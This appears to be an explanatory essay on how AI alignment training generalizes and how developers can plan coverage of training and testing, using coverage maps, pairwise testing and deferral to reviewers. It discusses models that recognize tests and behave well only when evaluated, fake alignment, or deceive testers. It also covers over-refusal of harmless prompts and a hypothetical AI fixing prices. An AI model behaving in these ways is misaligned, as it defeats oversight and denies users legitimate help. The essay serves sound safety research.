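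The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but they got only 86 percent of families entirely right on average. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on single tries and 92.4 percent on families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have gotten only about 70 percent of families right (0.978^16). Its errors cluster on particular prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on families came from prompts that a model got wrong every time. Testing a different prompt repeatedly would not reveal those failures.

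Success on three prompts in a family gave little information about the fourth. Among the top twelve models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any error had errors on only one prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5 percent of families right, compared with the 77.4 percent expected if failures on the four prompts had been unrelated. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Models failed that prompt in 78 of 108 runs (72 percent) and the other three in 11 of 324 (about 3 percent), so a tester who tried only those three would have greatly underestimated the failure rate on the fourth.

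Models from competing companies shared these failures, so a second model may be a poor check on the first. Some of the failures look like the pump example. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked the detail that had changed.

The test exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail. Errors of visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about judgments such as whether to refuse a request. People got 91 percent of the original prompts right on a single try. But the selection does not explain the contrast within families, since it applied to every prompt.

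### Whether simplicity favors the intended values

The optimistic view is that good conduct has a simpler description than the alternatives. A model that is honest only in training needs a way to recognize training, which a model that is honest everywhere does not need. Emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code can make a model worse in general, gives this view some support because it suggests that much of good and bad conduct is a single trait in models. Training on thoughtful advice might then make a model better in general, and the results from Anthropic fit that prediction.

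In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that simplicity could just as easily favor the wrong values. Two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that satisfies the trainers on most examples may be simpler than the values.

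They support this with a result from *singular learning theory*, which studies which solutions become most probable as data accumulate. Suppose the intended solution has an average training error that is lower by a, but is more complex by c on the theory's scale. With n examples, the simpler, unintended solution remains more probable as long as

n / ln n < c/a,

leaving out smaller terms. With a = 0.001 and c = 50, this holds up to about 671,000 examples. Until then the simpler solution wins, even though the training data favor the intended one.

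If the two solutions fit the training data equally well, a is zero and the condition holds for every n. More data of the same kind then only strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. The trainers need examples on which the two solutions produce different outputs, such as the request to turn off both pumps.

The theory describes an ideal form of statistical inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers did follow a similar path, approaching a simpler solution before settling on a more complex one. The simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one had memorized the training tasks. So the same mechanism can help or harm, depending on which solution is simpler.

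Failed predictions can also expose errors in a model's knowledge, but not in its values. If a model has learned the wrong boiling point for a liquid, its predictions will eventually fail, and a capable model can trace the mistake. A model that has learned to please people when it should be honest may find nothing to correct, because that error doesn't make its predictions fail. Good generalization in mathematics or programming is therefore weak evidence of good generalization in values.

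Some researchers would reply that developers have improved AI for years by trial and error, without a theory of generalization. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare this to the early steam engine, which engineers also developed by tinkering. As engineers raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and running the engines safely came to require a better understanding of thermodynamics.

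The dispute is hard to settle because how simple a rule is depends on how it is described. "Exactly one pump must run" is short in English, but the score that matches it has a higher degree than the wrong score. For a small network with yes-or-no inputs, a researcher can work out which score has the lowest degree. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a large language model and a set of human values, so developers can't use the preference for simplicity to predict what the model will do in a given untested situation.

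The experiments on language models show that training has consistent tendencies, which developers can use to choose better training data. But the experiments measured failure rates on prompts that researchers selected rather than drew independently from real use, so the results don't support even an average guarantee. Because training tends to produce simple functions, a trained network is less likely to contain the isolated bumps used in the lower-bound proofs, but also less likely to reproduce a real exception missing from the training data.

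## Planning coverage when no guarantee can be had

Developers who can't show that behavior changes slowly between examples still have to decide which examples to write. Engineers who test computer chips and self-driving cars face a similar choice, and many use *coverage-driven verification*. They list the factors that could affect a system's behavior and divide the possible situations into cells by those factors. Then they record on a *coverage map* how often they have tested each cell and how often the system failed there. Hollander, who spent years bringing the method to makers of self-driving cars, proposed on The Foretellix CTO Blog in 2026 that AI developers use such a map to plan both alignment training and testing.

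### Building and revising a coverage map

Hollander's example map has six factors: the type of temptation, what the model knows, any complicating circumstances, the model's role, the severity of the case and the principle at stake. Each factor has a list of values. The temptation might be profit, reputation or self-preservation, for instance. Testing every combination of all six would take too long, so developers start by crossing two factors at a time, such as temptation and role, and choose the values of the other four at random. They then work through these steps:

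1. Write a few training examples for every cell and train the model on them.
2. Test the model in every cell, and look for cells with few tests or many failures.
3. Vary the details of each failure to find out how far the problem extends, then add training examples for that whole area as well as for the cases that failed.
4. Test every cell again, and repeat this after any later training that could change the model's behavior.
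5. Revise the factors, then decide whether to release the model, restrict it or keep working.

Suppose an AI system that runs a simulated company secretly agrees on prices with a competitor. If the map has a cell for such agreements, the developers probably gave it too few examples. If nobody thought of price-fixing, the map needs a new factor or value, and many more tests in the existing cells might not have revealed the problem. Hollander considers such omissions especially dangerous and suggests looking for them in antitrust cases and corporate scandals, much as car engineers search accident databases. Developers can also split a value that proves too broad, such as profit into short-term and long-term profit. After release, they can record which cells real use falls into and shift their effort there.

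A failure rate on the map means little without the number of tests it is based on. In Hollander's illustration, an AI chief executive tempted by profit fails 0.5 percent of its tests, while an AI assistant tempted by self-preservation fails 1.1 percent. But the developers have run only 23 percent of the planned tests in the first cell and all of them in the second. If the 0.5 percent comes from one failure in 200 tests, the true rate could be as high as 2.4 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the first cell could have the higher failure rate.

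### How many tests the map needs

Six factors with ten values each make a million combinations. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests, because each test covers 15 pairs at once, one for each choice of two factors. Any two factors have 100 pairs of values, and each test covers only one of those, so covering every pair takes at least 100 tests.

A simple recipe does it with 121. Pretend that each factor has eleven values, numbered 0 to 10, and label each test with two numbers, a and b, that also run from 0 to 10. In that test, the six factors take the values

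a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b, a + 5b,

keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Because 11 is a prime number, the values of any two factors determine a and b, so every pair of values occurs in exactly one test. Wherever the made-up eleventh value appears, the tester can substitute any real one. Similar recipes with more numbers cover larger combinations.

| Factors needed to trigger a failure | Minimum number of tests | Tests with the recipe |
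|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 121 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,331 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 14,641 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 161,051 |

The number of tests needed to cover every pair of values from different factors grows slowly with the number of factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that one tool could cover all pairs for 20 factors of ten values each with 180 tests.

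Covering every pair of values finds every failure only if each failure depends on at most two factors and appears whenever the values that trigger it occur. The 121 tests contain at most 2,420 of the 20,000 possible combinations of three values, or about 12 percent, so they would probably miss a failure that needs three particular values.

Language models also fail on some tries and succeed on others, so one passed test per cell proves little. By the 3/n rule, showing that a cell's failure rate is below 1 percent takes 300 tests in that cell, all passed. With 100 cells for each pair of factors, the plan needs at least 30,000 tests. For the bound to hold in all 1,500 cells at once with 95 percent confidence, it needs about 103,000.

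### Whether failures depend on only two factors

In ordinary software, most failures do. Kuhn and colleagues reviewed several kinds of systems:

- Of 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyze, testing all pairs would have caught 97 percent of the flaws. The most complex flaw needed four conditions.
- In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.
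- In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, testing all pairs caught over 80 percent of some types of bugs but only about half of the others.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, therefore warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. On a map with only six factors, covering combinations of six means running all million tests. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method may work less well when failures depend on a sequence of events, which is a serious limitation for long conversations and for AI agents that take many steps.

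The evidence from ordinary software may not carry over to neural networks. Programmers write rules with a few conditions each, but a network can combine thousands of features in one decision. Testers have nevertheless adopted the method for language models, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). *TestifAI* (2026) notes that the method still assumes that most failures involve only a few factors.

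In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) checked how well pairwise testing works on models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in 20 ways, such as blurring it slightly or heavily, and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors. They tested all 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions on four small open models.

For the two Qwen models, 26 to 29 percent of the questions that survived each alteration on its own failed under at least one combination. In one case, the model gave the right answer, "black", when either the image was slightly blurred or the question contained a few misread letters, but answered "brown" when both changes were present. Fewer than 0.6 percent of the combined tests failed, so an average failure rate would have made the problem look minor. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90 percent recurred, so most were not random noise.

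Pairwise testing treated the type and strength of each alteration as four separate factors. It needed 25 tests per question and found only 53 to 57 percent of the vulnerable questions. With the same number of tests, starting with the strongest alterations found 65 to 68 percent, and starting with combinations that had often made other models fail found about 80 percent. Records of earlier failures were therefore a better guide than even coverage, but testing based on them missed about a fifth of the vulnerable questions.

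Developers can also use each test's result to choose the next test. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts by features such as topic, tone and number of spelling errors. Eight features with five values each give more than 390,000 combinations, which would take over 20 days to test at five seconds each. The method starts with random combinations, keeps those that came closest to causing a failure, and mixes and changes their features to make new prompts. In the same time, it found on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods. Because the search concentrates on weak spots, its results can't be used to estimate a failure rate. It may also leave large parts of the map untested, so developers still need the map for those parts.

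### Which training examples help

One way to use a limited number of examples is to spread them out. Wang and Gu (2025), in *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More*, started with a random example from a collection of 20,000 instructions and responses. They repeatedly added the example farthest from all those already chosen, until they had 10,000. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on this set reached a given training loss in 148 minutes, compared with 281 minutes for one trained on 10,000 random examples. Its accuracy on new questions was 43.20 percent, almost the same as the other model's 43.09 percent.

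Spreading the examples therefore saved training time but hardly improved the result. The model was already two years old, and the data were general instructions rather than alignment examples. The same selection method did worst in the experiments with labels that force a classifier's answer.

Targeting the places where the right answer changes has a larger effect. In September 2026, *Safety for Whom?* reported training Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. The model first wrote its own refusals to harmful prompts, but it failed to produce a usable one for about 20 percent of them. A simple procedure would have dropped those prompts from the training data. They may be the hardest cases, so dropping them could leave a gap near the boundary between requests to refuse and questions to answer. Repeated attempts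 with stronger instructions reduced the failure rate to 0.2 percent.

Filling gaps only on the harmful side led the model to refuse harmless prompts too. Training on these refusals alone raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests from 9 to 85 percent, but it also raised the rate from 2 to 74 percent on a separate collection of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous.

In another comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 harmless prompts, each written as a counterpart to a harmful one. On new pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.9 to 4.2 percent, but the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse rose by half, from 8.1 to 12.3 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each answer to a harmful request could do. The results cover one political topic and mostly one model.

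Adding more examples of the same kind may do little. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed 1,601 training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and tested them on small open models. For seven of the ten kinds, the number of training examples had almost no correlation with a method's score (between −0.12 and 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1).

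The other three were exceptions to varying degrees. For power seeking, the best tenth of methods used 530 examples on average and the worst tenth used 286. For made-up claims, the correlation was just as strong, but the best methods used only about 4 percent more examples than the worst. The correlation for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring was weaker and was based on only 34 methods.

This evidence is observational, and the methods differed in how they trained the model and filtered the data, so the study can't show the effect of adding examples to a fixed method. Each training run also lasted only about 30 minutes, which may have limited the benefit of larger datasets.

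Variety in the tests mattered. The agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks from different sources for each kind of misbehavior. When Chen and colleagues gave them only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. In a separate experiment, an agent used about 2,400 examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version on an audit of the ten kinds of misbehavior (65 percent compared with 72 percent). The audit did not cover other kinds. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark. A coverage map has the same weakness when it leaves out a factor.

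### Broadening the training set

Most alignment examples come from conversations and short tasks, which seldom involve the decisions that worry researchers most, such as whether to evade human control. Some researchers therefore propose adding examples of high-stakes decisions and varying the setting, length and details of all the examples.

Adding factors thins the coverage. A set of 100,000 examples can fill at most a tenth of the million combinations of six factors with ten values each, and at most a hundredth of the combinations if a seventh such factor is added. The thinning matters less for details that should not affect the answer, such as names and formatting, because developers need only enough variety in those to keep the model from relying on them. For factors that do change the right answer, each addition makes the gaps larger. Even so, a few examples of a high-stakes decision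 are probably better than none, as long as developers don't mistake them for a cover.

A more serious objection is that models may learn to recognize the added situations as tests. Scenarios in which an AI could seize power tend to look artificial, and a model trained on many of them could learn to behave well only when a situation looks artificial. Something similar may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose good results on the blackmail test did not fully carry over to unfamiliar situations.

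Hollander suggests randomizing the technical details that could reveal a test, but expects an arms race as models get better at noticing them. In experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more likely to mention being tested. That check misses a model that notices the test but doesn't mention it. Developers can also keep entire cells of the map out of training and use them only for testing. If the model does much worse in those cells, its good record elsewhere probably depends on having seen similar situations.

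### Adversaries and long tasks

In an introduction to another copy of the Foretellix CTO Blog post, Hollander calls the proposal an argument by analogy and "not a result". Hollander is fairly confident that parts of the method will transfer to alignment but sees two major difficulties.

The method measures how often a system fails. Like any average guarantee, this works for accidents but not against an adversary. Hollander argues that training a mostly well-behaved model to handle unusual situations is closer to preventing accidents than to stopping an attacker. That argument does not apply if the model itself is trying to deceive its testers. In a later post on The Foretellix CTO Blog, Hollander is "much less confident" that the method can help with strategic deception.

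Long tasks are also hard to map. An AI chief executive would make decisions for months, dealing with competitors, regulators and its own board. Testing it requires simulating all this believably in minutes. The larger problem is that every new type of business and every new strategy can bring in new factors, so the developers can't list them all, even in principle. Hollander suggests checking one type of business at a time, or organizing the map by types of harm instead, but calls this perhaps the hardest problem and leaves it open.

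A commenter on the post objected that coverage matters little if developers aim to give a model good character, since executives do not become more ethical by gaining experience. Hollander replied that developers still have to find out where the character training worked and where it didn't. The reply is convincing because training on principles can make a model behave well in many situations without showing anyone where the good behavior stops.

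### Situations that nobody can safely sample

Some cells must stay empty however large the budget. Developers can't give an AI system a real opportunity to take control of a country's power grid to see whether it declines. In an essay on controlling the motivations of advanced AI, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". The system has to behave well in dangerous situations after being trained and tested only in safe ones, and if it fails, the developers may not get to try again.

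Other situations are safe but impossible or impractical to test. Nobody can currently test how a model would act if someone had just cured cancer, and tasks that take months are too slow to use in large numbers. The set of safe situations also shrinks as systems become more capable, so the most capable systems may have the fewest usable examples. Carlsmith's example is a system so good at manipulation that talking to it at length is dangerous.

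A simulated opportunity is an obvious substitute, but a model that hides its aims could behave well in this or any other test that it detects.

Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because people trust close friends not to kill them without ever having tested it, and engineers landed astronauts on the moon at the first attempt. A system also only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. Carlsmith proposes that developers first make sure the system follows instructions in safe situations and isn't faking good behavior. They could then study changes that resemble the shift from safe to dangerous situations but are safe to test, for example by training a model on low-stakes decisions and checking how it handles somewhat higher stakes. Carlsmith acknowledges that the attempts to rule out faking could easily fail. Even if they succeed, this evidence supports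 a prediction about the dangerous cases and can't replace examples of them.

### Deferring far from any example

When developers can't fill a gap, they can limit what the system does there. Hollander's options include removing some of the system's functions, passing harder cases to a person and not releasing the system. A separate program could measure the distance from each new request to the nearest labeled example and send the request to a reviewer if the distance is more than δ. It could also send requests whose nearest examples have opposite labels, since these are close to the decision boundary.

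The review workload depends on how many requests fall outside the cover. If a service receives a million requests a day and 2 percent are too far from any example, reviewers must handle 20,000 a day. At five minutes each, that takes about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 people working eight-hour days. A larger δ reduces the workload but lets the system act on weaker evidence. Each reviewed request can also become a new labeled example, so the cover grows where people use the system.

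This fallback is only as reliable as the measure of distance. An attacker can look for dangerous requests that the program places close to harmless examples, or send more strange requests than the reviewers can handle. Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when the system's work is too complicated for them to judge.

If an AI agent might have unintended aims, the check has to run outside the model, because the agent could choose not to ask for instructions. Deferring is also not always safe. A self-driving car can't wait for instructions in the middle of a busy intersection, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors without them. The developer has to keep the system out of situations where neither acting nor waiting is safe, for example by limiting where the car may drive or which records the agent can change.
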